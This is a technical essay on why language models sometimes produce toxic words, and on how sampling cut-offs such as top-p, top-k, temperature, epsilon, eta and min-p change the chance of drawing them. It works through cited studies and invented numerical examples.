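Averaging the ratios of a text's individual steps can give a very misleading ratio for the whole text. Suppose a text has 100 steps, each with a tail mass of one tenth. At 99 of them the context is civil, and toxic tokens have a probability of 0.02%, all of it in the tail. At the remaining step a character is shouting, and toxic tokens have a probability of 10%, all of it in the head. The average of the 100 ratios is 9.9, close to the maximum. But the toxic probabilities of the civil steps add up to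 only 0.0198, compared with 0.1 for the shouting step. Only 16.5% of the total toxic probability is therefore in the tail, which makes the ratio for the whole text 1.65. Cutting off the tail at every step would reduce the expected number of toxic tokens by 7%.

Toxic words can therefore be improbable in almost every context even when most of the toxic words in a text come from the head of the model's predictions. The ratio depends on how many angry passages the text contains. It could be near 10 for a set of gentle stories and below 1 for a comment thread full of insults.

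### What else is in the tail

In the example with a ratio of 5, toxic tokens hold only half a percent of the tail's probability. Some of the rest belongs to tokens that would continue the text well. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) plots the next-token distribution of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, given only the word "Taylor". Many plausible continuations have low probabilities, and some implausible ones rank above them.

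Much of the rest of the tail is junk. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists stray tokens that interrupted a model's reasoning about puzzles, including reserved placeholders from the vocabulary and Chinese, Ethiopic and Tibetan characters. Some appeared in the middle of English sentences. The most probable token at these steps was usually a sensible one, often "the". Each stray token had an extremely low probability, but according to the report, there were so many of them that one was occasionally sampled.

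None of the listed tokens is a slur, but the developers found them with a filter for rare tokens, which could easily have missed a common swear word. The examples show that a draw from the far tail can be meaningless without being offensive, but not how often such draws are offensive.

### Slurs in several pieces

Many toxic words span several tokens. GPT-2 builds its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) explains that this procedure starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text into a new token, so rarer words stay in pieces. The lists that Lee and colleagues drew from GPT-2 contain whole words such as "idiots" and "losers" alongside fragments such as "degener" and "disgr".

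How a word splits depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. According to *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), the tokenizer of Google's model BERT splits "moron" into "mo" and "ron". *TweetEval* (2020) compared a general tokenizer with one trained on Twitter. Of the tasks it covered, the number of pieces differed most on tweets collected for detecting hate speech, but only by 6.8%. The paper attributes this difference to non-standard words such as insults. Deliberate misspellings probably add to the problem, and the study behind Monash Lens' article found 201 forms of "fuck" alone.

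The probability of a split word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(\text{moron}) = P(\text{mo}) \times P(\text{ron} \mid \text{mo})$$

Suppose "mo" has a probability of 0.2% and "ron" follows it 60% of the time, so the whole insult has a probability of 0.12%. "Mo" is improbable but doesn't look toxic. "Ron" counts as the toxic token because it completes the insult, but it is the most probable token at its step. A tally of toxic tokens would therefore place this insult in the head of the distribution, even though a cut-off would have prevented it by removing "mo".

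The first piece may instead be in the head if it also begins several common, harmless words, and the piece that turns it into a slur may be in the tail. Truncation blocks a split word whenever any of its pieces falls outside the nucleus, so you have to check the piece at every step to find out whether the word will be blocked.

Gehman and colleagues had to deal with this when they built a filter to stop GPT-2 from writing words on a blocklist. The filter stores each banned word as a sequence of tokens and blocks the token that would complete it, because blocking the first token would also block harmless words that start with it.

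Pieces of words can also mislead a toxicity classifier. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) points out that stopping a text after a fixed number of tokens can cut the last word short. If the remaining piece is "ass", a classifier may flag a harmless text.

### What researchers have measured

Zhang and colleagues conducted the most recent study of the vocabulary of toxic output, examining prompts and continuations where the output scored at least 0.8 for toxicity. They used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the toxic result, split the tokens into high-influence and low-influence groups, and labelled the high-influence ones by part of speech. Nouns were the largest class, at 25% of the high-influence tokens in prompts and 34% in continuations. Verbs made up 14% and 11%, respectively. Terms for minority groups appeared often among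 the nouns.

This fits the idea that toxic words tend to be improbable. A slot for a noun, as in "My neighbour is a", can usually be filled by many words, each with only a small share of the probability. But the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues do not say what share of all tokens were nouns, so it is unclear whether nouns are over-represented. Their method also produces some strange results. In one example, it put "go" and "a" in the high-influence group and the two obscene words beside them in the low-influence group. And they did not report the tokens' probabilities, which are separate from their influence on toxicity.

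Lee and colleagues came closer to a direct measurement. They took 295 prompts after which GPT-2 Medium's next token was "shit" and tracked that token's average probability from layer to layer. Because they chose the prompts for that outcome, their figures describe how a swear word becomes one of the model's most probable next tokens. Showing that swear words usually sit in the tail would require their probability in ordinary prose, which these figures don't measure.

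Measuring that also requires deciding which uses of a word count as toxic. *HALTT* (2026), a historical lexicon of hateful terms, records four neutral senses of "pansy" and three derogatory ones, and warns that its word counts do not separate them. A simple word list would count the flower's name as toxic even in a gardening manual, where it would be among a model's more probable predictions.

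## How one unlikely word can make a passage toxic

Toxic words are improbable at most steps, but a model samples 200 times to write a 200-token story, so the small chances of drawing one add up. Once a toxic word is in the text, it can change what the model writes next.

### How small chances add up

Let $m$ be the tail mass and $t$ the toxic share of the tail's probability. At each step, full sampling draws from the tail with probability $m$, and a draw from the tail is toxic with probability $t$. The chance of drawing a toxic token from the tail is therefore $mt$ per step, and the chance of getting through $n$ steps without one is $(1 - mt)^n$. That gives

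$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - mt)^n$$

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Suppose 100 of them are toxic, and their share of the tail's probability, $t$, equals their share of the vocabulary, about 0.002. With a tail mass of 0.1, the chance of sampling a toxic token from the tail is about one in 5,000 at each step. Over 200 tokens, the maximum length of the stories that Xu and colleagues generated, the chance of sampling at least one is 3.9%, or about one story in 26.

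| Length in tokens | Tail mass 0.1 | Tail mass 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 33% |

Doubling the tail mass almost doubles the chance that a story contains a toxic word, as long as that chance is small, because two toxic draws rarely fall in the same story. If a model's distribution is so flat that its tail is too heavy, the number of stories with a toxic word should rise nearly in proportion to the tail mass.

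A rate of one in 5,000 is 0.02%, close to the share of swear words on Australian websites (0.022%), so the guess of 100 toxic tokens is plausible. The formula covers only draws from the tail, but a toxic word in a story can also come from the head.

### Where the estimate errs

The value of $t$ is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes from counting tokens, which would be right only if every token in the tail were equally probable. The most common swear words are more frequent than most of the vocabulary, so in informal writing they probably have more than an equal share of the tail's probability, which makes the estimate of $t$ too low. In a legal contract, the estimate is probably too high.

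Assuming a constant tail mass of 0.1 tends to overestimate the tail. With the cut-off at $p = 0.9$, the tail holds at most a tenth of the probability, and often less. If a single token has a probability of 97%, it makes up the whole nucleus and leaves a tail mass of 3%.

Treating all stories alike also makes the estimate too high. Suppose one story in ten had ten times the average probability of a toxic word at each step, and the others had zero. Each of those stories would have a 33% chance of containing a toxic word, which averages to 3.3% over all stories instead of 3.9%. The expected number of toxic words would be the same, but more of them would fall in the same stories. Variation from step to step within a story makes almost no difference to the estimate.

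The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, which can make its estimate too low or too high. A harmless word from the tail, like "gangster" in the picnic story, can make a first swear word more likely, so an estimate based on ordinary civil text would be too low. Any swearing that follows the first swear word doesn't change the chance of at least one. But it would raise $t$ if a researcher measured $t$ on a model's finished stories, and the formula would then overestimate that chance.

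### Why repeated generation finds rare events

The same arithmetic works for whole texts. If each text has a chance $q$ of being toxic, the chance that at least one of $k$ texts is toxic is $1 - (1-q)^k$.

Gehman and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 write 10,000 texts of up to 20 tokens without a prompt. To see what a user would get from a smaller batch, they drew batches at random from this pool, 1,000 times for each batch size. A batch of 25 had a 33% chance of containing a toxic text. Every text started from the same blank page, so $q$ was the same for all of them, and the formula can be solved for it:

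$$q = 1 - (1 - 0.33)^{1/25} \approx 1.6\%$$

If each text has a 1.6% chance of being toxic, a batch of 100 has an 80% chance of containing at least one toxic text. This is why GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 over 25 texts to 0.65 over 100. Most of the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested reached a maximum above 0.9 within 1,000 texts. The 1.6% figure is more useful to someone who asks for a single text, but a company that generates millions should expect some extremely toxic ones.

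The 1.6% figure counts against the tail argument, because Gehman and colleagues used top-p at 0.9, which excludes the last tenth of the probability. GPT-2 therefore wrote all of those toxic texts from the nucleus. By the estimate above, restoring the tail would put a toxic token into another 0.4% of 20-token texts, a quarter as many. The comparison is rough, because the 1.6% counts texts that a classifier scored as toxic, while the 0.4% counts texts with a toxic token and depends on a guess for $t$. Still, for the tail to add as many toxic texts as the nucleus supplied, $t$ would have to be about 0.8%, four times the guess.

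A text that contains a toxic word may still not score as toxic. The classifier scores the whole text, and one swear word probably counts for less among 1,000 tokens than among 20. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, report an average maximum toxicity of 0.369 for GPT-2 Large's 1,000-token continuations, slightly below the 0.385 for shorter ones. From the compounding formula alone, we would expect a large increase. However, *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a bilingual model of that name, reports that Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length. To keep comparisons fair, the team scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation.

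### A sampled word becomes context

If one toxic token makes later toxic tokens more likely, a single draw from the tail can make a passage more toxic than the formula predicts.

Suppose the chance of a toxic token is 0.02% per step in a civil story but rises to 1% after the first toxic token. As before, 3.9% of 200-token stories contain at least one. The first arrives about halfway through on average, and the remaining 100 or so tokens, at 1% each, contain one more on average. This feedback doubles the number of toxic tokens but not the number of stories that contain them, so it would raise a model's average toxicity score by making stories that are already toxic more so.

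The main evidence for feedback comes from comparing toxic and civil prompts. Gehman and colleagues gave about 100,000 prompts, averaging 12 tokens, to GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL, one set to write like a web page and the other like Wikipedia. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, with top-p at 0.9. GPT-2 had an 88% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation after a toxic prompt and a 48% chance after a civil one. The other models ranged from 82% to 90% after toxic prompts and from 44% to 60% after civil ones.

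The gap between 48% and 88% understates the difference in risk, because a figure near 100% has little room to rise. If every prompt of a given kind carried the same risk, 48% would correspond to about 2.6% of individual continuations being toxic, and 88% to 8.1%, about three times as many.

These scores are from 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations with a newer version of Perspective, toxicity was lower after both kinds of prompt. When they also rescored the prompts, so that the same standard decided which prompts counted as toxic, the figures rose again, especially after toxic prompts. The exact percentages are out of date, but the contrast between the two kinds of prompt still holds.

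In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. They sampled 10,000 prompts from the same set and generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each, using top-k with $k = 40$. The toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts. *GLM-130B* reports the same trend for its own model and for GPT-3.

Du and colleagues also scored the original human continuations, which became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. They say the prompt sometimes influences the model too strongly, for instance when the model repeats phrases. The human scores are a poor baseline for judging this influence because, as they partly explain, many of the civil prompts are the first halves of toxic sentences. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether a model continues an abusive text more readily than a person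 would.

### Prompts are only a stand-in

The gap between 48% and 88% probably overstates the effect of one stray word. The other words in a toxic prompt usually share its hostile or vulgar tone, and they would make toxic continuations more likely even without the swear word. When the model samples a swear word from the tail in an otherwise civil passage, it may return to the earlier tone within a sentence.

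Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2's continuations contained more profanity when the prompts did, but the correlation was weak, at 0.169. They suggest the model may be copying, since language models tend to repeat their input. Mentions of groups also carried over from prompts to continuations, with a correlation of 0.13 for "woman", "gay" and "black" and 0.08 for "man", "straight" and "white". These are all comparisons between different prompts. To isolate the effect of one word, you would have to insert a swear word into a civil passage and an equally improbable harmless word into a copy, then compare what the model writes next.

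Researchers have run this kind of experiment with mistakes in place of swear words. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers during a long task. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at its hundredth turn, and larger models were still susceptible. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. Some overlap is inevitable with so few options, but the researchers had picked the mistakes at random from the available choices, not from the model's own distribution. A model can therefore repeat something it would have been unlikely to produce by itself, and this has to be possible for one unlikely toxic word to make the text after it toxic.

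Models sometimes recover from an error in their context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases where a model had correctly judged a draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without the draft, while models in the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than without it. Whether a model can also recover from a stray insult is an open question, and a base model has no step for checking what it has written.

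### Toxic passages without toxic tokens

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a toxic passage contains a toxic token. Gehman and colleagues tested something close to this with a blocklist filter. The filter reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a civil prompt would be toxic only from 48% to 43%.

Solving for $q$ again gives the share of individual texts that were toxic. For the prompted rows, this assumes that all prompts of the same kind were equally likely to produce toxic text.

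| Prompt | Chance of a toxic text in 25: no filter | With filter | Share of toxic texts: no filter | With filter | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 27% | 1.59% | 1.25% | −21% |
| Civil | 48% | 43% | 2.58% | 2.22% | −14% |
| Toxic | 88% | 81% | 8.13% | 6.43% | −21% |

The figures for prompted text may understate the filter's effect. If a prompt led to ten toxic continuations before the filter and three after, the prompt counts as a failure both times. In unprompted text, which doesn't have this problem, the filter removed about a fifth of the toxic texts.

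The blocklist is one reason for the modest effect. Gehman and colleagues used Shutterstock's *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-image company made to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its search box. Shutterstock calls the selection subjective and says it chose words it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at. A list made for that purpose can leave out many ordinary insults. Blocking a word also shifts its probability to other words, and in a hostile sentence many of these are hostile too.

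In online comments written by people, annotators usually found the toxicity in a small part of the text. For a 2021 competition, they highlighted the words that made comments toxic. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that they marked at least one passage in 8,101 of 8,629 toxic comments, or 94%. The comments averaged 35 words, and the marked passages averaged 2.29. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that in a second collection, from Twitter and Gab, only 1.8% of toxic posts had no marked passage.

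But the marked words are often mild. Examples in *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) include "stupid" and the "silly" in "You're just silly." The annotators marked nothing in a comment that called some people "silver spoon parasites". The 94% also doesn't measure how well a perfect blocklist could work, because annotators were instructed to look for such words, and a comment may stay toxic after you delete them.

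A word filter worked much better in a later experiment. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) added one to their own method, which steers a model away from tokens that would make the text more toxic. On prompts especially likely to provoke toxic text, the toxic rate of Meta's Llama 2 was 94% with the weakest steering and 50% once they added the filter. These prompts mostly drew out swearing, which a word list can catch. Without any steering, Llama 2's text scored 0.93 for profanity and 0.31 for threats. The filter also made the text less natural. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 5.7 to 14.2. Ko and colleagues add that word lists cannot reliably prevent biased statements, because people can make these from neutral words.

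Gehman and colleagues' result therefore limits how much of the toxicity single tokens can explain. At $p = 0.9$, the words on the list accounted for only about a fifth of GPT-2's toxic unprompted texts. The fraction could be larger under full sampling, because the tail would add more swear words, which the filter would also remove, but Gehman and colleagues ran the filter only with the tail cut off. A broader definition of "toxic token" that included words like "silly" would cover more of the remaining texts, but such words are milder and often more common than slurs, so there is less reason to expect them in the tail.

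## What top-p and other cut-offs remove

With top-p at 0.9, GPT-2 still wrote toxic texts, some of which contained ordinary swear words. Whether a cut-off removes a swear word depends on how the model spreads its probability over the alternatives at that step.

### One toxic token in two contexts

Suppose a toxic token has a probability of 0.4% in two different contexts, and the model has GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

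The first context has a peaked distribution. One harmless token has a probability of 96%, two more have 2% and 0.8%, the toxic token has 0.4%, and all the other tokens share the last 0.8%. At p = 0.95, top-p keeps only the first token and removes the toxic token along with every harmless alternative, so the model is certain to write the first token.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) reports that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 in a document that starts with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other surname. GPT-2 also gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p removes "was".

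The second context has a flat distribution. Forty tokens have a probability of 1.5% each, which makes 60%. Another 75 tokens, including the toxic one, have 0.4% each, which makes 30%. The remaining 50,000 or so share the last 10%. At p = 0.9 the nucleus holds 115 tokens, and the toxic token is one of them. Rescaling then raises its probability:

$$\frac{0.004}{0.9} \approx 0.0044$$

Top-p therefore protects least where many continuations are plausible, as after "My neighbour is a". In an extreme case, Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand words after the prompt "The", about a fifth of the vocabulary. Those words probably include some of the most common swear words, because these are more frequent than most of the vocabulary.

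Top-p may still make a flat step less toxic overall if the rarer slurs in the tenth of the probability it removes total more than the 0.044 percentage points this token gains.

### The same token under other rules

Top-k gives the opposite results. With k = 40, it keeps the toxic token in the peaked context, where the token ranks fourth, and removes it in the flat one, where forty tokens rank above it.

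Top-k can also raise the probabilities of the surviving tokens by much more than top-p does. In the flat context, the forty most likely tokens hold 60% of the probability, so rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A swear word among them would go from 1.5% to 2.5%. Under top-p, the nucleus always holds at least p of the probability, so at p = 0.9 no token's probability can rise by more than a factor of about 1.11.

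Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, studied what this rescaling does to whole texts. In their example, a model using top-k sampling with k = 2 writes two words after "The cat sat on". Rescaling at each step gives "a fence" a probability of 12.5%. Discarding the word pairs that top-k excludes and rescaling the remaining pairs once gives it 3.8%. In tests on Llama 2 7B, the distortion was large for top-k and temperature and much smaller for top-p.

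A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling. The toxic token falls to about 0.002% in the peaked context but only to 0.16% in the flat one, because the competing tokens there are not much more likely than it is.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed two rules that would keep reasonable words like "was" after "My name". Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed floor, ε. At ε = 0.0009, or 0.09%, the toxic token survives in both contexts. The fixed floor is too high after a prompt like "The", where thousands of good continuations each have a tiny probability. Eta sampling therefore lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out. It keeps every token whose probability exceeds

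$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-h}\right), \qquad h = -\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads. The floor stays at 0.0009 in the peaked context and drops to about 0.00012 in the flat one, where $h$ is about 5.5. The toxic token's probability is above the floor in both contexts.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the floor in min-p sampling as a base value times the highest token probability at each step, and suggests a base between 0.05 and 0.1. With a base of 0.1, the floor is 9.6% in the peaked context, so only the most probable token can be sampled. In the flat context the floor is 0.15%, so the toxic token can still be sampled.

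| Rule | Toxic token, peaked context | Toxic token, flat context |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0.44% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.40% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.16% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 0.40% | 0.44% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0.40% | 0.44% |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | 0 | 0.44% |

Hewitt and colleagues criticize top-p for cutting fairly probable words in contexts where a few words hold most of the probability. But these cuts also remove the toxic token, so a rule that avoids them can improve the quality of the text while making toxic output more likely.

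### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. They tested Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a temperature of 1.5, it solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, with 36.1% against 35.2%. They also reported that human readers preferred min-p's output.

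Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed this evidence and disagreed with the original paper, which had left out the third of the human scores that came from sampling without any cut-off. When they included those scores, min-p was significantly better in five of twelve comparisons of quality and diversity, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They then ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and a tuned version, and gave every sampling rule the same number of settings to try. Min-p did about as well as the others.

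Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p sometimes helps at high temperatures, but point out that every sampling rule produces worse text at those temperatures than at ordinary ones. So someone who keeps the temperature at 1 or below has little reason to expect better text from min-p. The dispute did not cover whether min-p affects toxicity.

### Why the order of temperature and top-p matters

A program that offers both temperature and top-p has to apply one of them first. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used packages for running open models, apply temperature first. A fourth, llama.cpp, truncates first by default.

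In the peaked context, suppose the temperature is 2 and p is 0.9. If top-p is applied first, it keeps only the 96% token, so the temperature has no effect. If temperature is applied first, it takes the square root of every probability and then rescales them, which raises the smallest ones by the largest factor. The leading token falls from 96% to under 5%, and top-p then keeps about 45,000 tokens to reach 0.9, including the toxic token at 0.33%.

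*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* found the same pattern in practice as in the invented figures. When temperature was applied before truncation, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by top-p from 2 to about 90,000, but the median for min-p rose only from 1 to 14. When truncation came first, temperature did not change which tokens each rule kept.

Nguyen and colleagues, who apply temperature before the cut-off, show one such step. In a sentence defining a rainbow, their model gave the next word "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 reduced this to 34.4%. Top-p raised it only to 38.2%, whereas min-p raised it to 80.9% and left "sunlight" as the only alternative.

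Min-p is not reliably safer, though. In the invented peaked context at a temperature of 2, a base of 0.1 removes the toxic token, but a base of 0.05 keeps it along with the three harmless tokens ranked above it. Because min-p removes the other 50,000 tokens, the toxic token has a 5% chance of being sampled, fifteen times its chance under top-p.

At low temperatures, applying temperature before top-p makes top-p stricter. In the flat context, a temperature of 0.5 raises the combined share of the forty most likely tokens from 60% to 88%. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps only twelve of the 75 tokens in the next group, so it probably removes the toxic token. If top-p is applied first, it keeps all 75, and the toxic token has a 0.16% chance of being sampled once temperature is applied. Two programs with identical settings can therefore differ in whether they can produce a given word, if they apply these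 steps in different orders.

Top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after it, because temperature never changes their ranking, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains. The order doesn't affect top-nσ either. It keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score, and temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same number. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proves the same property for a rule based on the steepest drop in the sorted scores, relative to their full range. Under these rules, a high temperature can't add a toxic token to the set, but it still raises the chances of an unlikely one already in it.

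The order of truncation and temperature also makes experiments harder to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Nguyen and colleagues truncated first in their original human study and applied temperature first in a second study, which they ran in response to the criticism.

### A guarantee about model errors

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* contains a proof that truncation can remove every token that should never appear. Let $p^*_i$ be the true probability of token $i$ in some context and $\hat p_i$ the model's estimate. Suppose the model never underestimates the logarithm of any token's probability by more than $\delta$. Then for every token

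$$\hat p_i \ \ge\ e^{-\delta}\, p^*_i$$

Now take a token whose true probability is zero. The true probabilities of all the other tokens sum to one, so the model must give those tokens at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for the impossible token. A cut-off that discards every token at or below

$$\tau = 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

will therefore discard all the impossible ones.

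This condition is hard to meet. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the threshold is about 1%. But if the model gives even one good token half its true probability, $\delta$ is at least 0.69 and the threshold rises to at least 50%, so at most one token would remain. Epsilon sampling's floor of 0.0009 provides the guarantee only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than about 0.09%.

The proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the missing probability goes to a single impossible token. A real model probably spreads its errors over thousands of tokens, in which case a much lower threshold removes most of them. The theorem helps explain why truncation works, but it doesn't guarantee that the settings people use will work.

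The guarantee also doesn't address toxicity. The paper uses the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in for the "true" distribution. People on the internet call their neighbours morons, so "moron" has a true probability above zero after "My neighbour is a". A cut-off could remove every token with a true probability of zero and still leave every insult that people write in that context. The guarantee would rule out a slur only where nobody would write it, such as halfway through a chemical formula.

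Thresholds also make the opposite error. The paper points out that they necessarily discard some tokens whose true probability is above zero, and these can include insults.

A cut-off also cannot lower an insult's probability to the rate at which people use it. Suppose people write an insult 0.1% of the time in some context and the model gives it a probability of 0.3%. A threshold above 0.3% removes the insult, and a lower one leaves it at slightly more than 0.3%.

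### What cut-offs cost

People often choose words that a cut-off would remove. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had five open models, from GPT-2 XL to Falcon 2 11B, predict each token of human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. They counted how often the writer's choice fell outside the set that a cut-off would keep.

| Cut-off | Human-chosen tokens it would remove |
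|---|---|
| k = 10 | 18.1% |
| k = 50 | 8.1% |
| p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

At p = 0.9, the model could not have written about 16 of the tokens in a 200-token passage written by a person. Each percentage point of probability that a cut-off removes rules out roughly 1% of the tokens that people would have chosen. The nucleus usually holds slightly more probability than p, so a cut-off at 0.9 removes 8% rather than 10%.

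Cut-offs mainly remove words that carry meaning. In a separate analysis of three sizes of GPT-2, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k sampling with k = 10 removed 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". With k = 50, it removed 24.4% and 2.7%. Slurs and insults are content words too, but nearly all the other words a cut-off removes are harmless.

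Epsilon and eta sampling remove fewer of the tokens that humans choose. In another comparison, epsilon sampling with a probability floor of 0.0003 removed 4.2% of human choices, while top-p at 0.9 removed 8.8%, although both kept about 90 tokens per step on average. This is partly because epsilon sampling keeps the alternatives in peaked contexts, like the one in the example above where the toxic token remained.

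Strict settings also make text repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase such as "I don't know" recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring. To escape the loop, the model has to draw a less likely token, but a low p may remove all of those. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests, eta sampling broke out of repetition better than top-p did. Lowering the temperature also reduces variety, although it improves the quality of individual texts.

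It is unclear whether cut-offs disproportionately remove dialect words or the words that minority groups use for themselves. Garcés Arias and colleagues used only English fiction, encyclopedia articles and news, and did not break down the results by dialect. Cut-offs probably remove some dialect words, because words that are rare in the training text often have a low probability. But a passage already written in a dialect makes further dialect words more likely, so cut-offs may keep some of them. The study's method could settle the question if someone ran it on writing in, for example, African American English and compared the losses with those for standard English on the same subjects.

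### Default settings

Most people who run an open model probably use the settings its developer recommends. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) list the recommended settings they used for seven model families. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) give the defaults of three more models.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
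| Llama 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | none | Klerings and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | Klerings and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | not set | 0.95 | 64 | Klerings and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | none | Klerings and colleagues |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.90 | none | Klerings and colleagues |
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.7 | 0.95 | none | Klerings and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | none | Klerings and colleagues |
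| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | Li and colleagues |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 1.1 | 0.95 | none | Li and colleagues |

All ten use a top-p between 0.8 and 0.95, and most combine it with a temperature below 1. These settings already remove most of the tail. Qwen 2.5's combination removes the toxic token from both invented contexts, since its top-k of 20 keeps only half of the forty leading tokens in the flat context.

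When a model's developer recommended no sampling settings, Klerings and colleagues used a temperature of 1, no top-p and k = 50. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that settings inherited from a software library may truncate more of the distribution than the setting under study. For example, a researcher who raises p to 1 while k = 50 is still active may think the model is sampling from its whole distribution when it is choosing from only fifty tokens.

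Users of a commercial model can change only the settings that the company makes available. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, write that top-k or top-p is either a default or an option in OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but they do not specify which versions let users adjust it. Garcés Arias and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, say they could not control decoding in these models beyond the companies' defaults. Access may therefore differ between models from the same company, so anyone repeating a sweep of temperature or top-p on a commercial model would need to check the documentation for that version.

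## Whether and why a model's distribution is flatter than its training text

The third premise of the tail argument is that GPT-2's distribution is flatter than the text it learned from, so the tail has more probability than it should. This excess would make cut-offs more important. Xu and colleagues supported the premise with averages over many contexts, but sampling and truncation work on one context at a time, and a model can be accurate on average while being too flat at every step.

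### Flat on average and flat at each step

To get a model's average distribution, you average the next-token probability it gives each token over many positions in a text. You can then compare the result with how often each token occurs in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus discusses neighbours in a friendly tone half the time and an angry tone the other half, and only two words ever follow "My neighbour is a". If a model doesn't distinguish between the tones, it makes the same prediction in both cases.

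| Context | "teacher" in the text | "teacher" in the model | "moron" in the text | "moron" in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 98% | 59% | 2% | 41% |
| Angry | 20% | 59% | 80% | 41% |
| Average | 59% | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Overall, the model produces exactly as many insults as the text contains, but it produces about twenty times as many in friendly passages and half as many in angry ones. Its distribution is therefore flatter than the text's in both contexts.

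A model's average distribution can also be flatter than the text's even when each of its predictions is sharper. Suppose the text uses "teacher" 70% of the time and "moron" 30% of the time in every context. A model that is certain of "teacher" in half of the contexts and certain of "moron" in the other half gives each word an average probability of 50%.

If the tail is everything outside a cut-off at p = 0.9, it holds at most a tenth of the probability, however flat the distribution is. Flattening the distribution puts more tokens into the nucleus. The third premise therefore makes sense only as a claim that the model gives too much probability to particular tokens, those that people seldom or never use in a given context.

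### The comparison with WebText

Xu and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in WebText, the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and compared these frequencies with the average probability GPT-2 gives each token. The correlation was 0.9617, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They plotted the 200 most frequent tokens and concluded that GPT-2's distribution is flatter overall.

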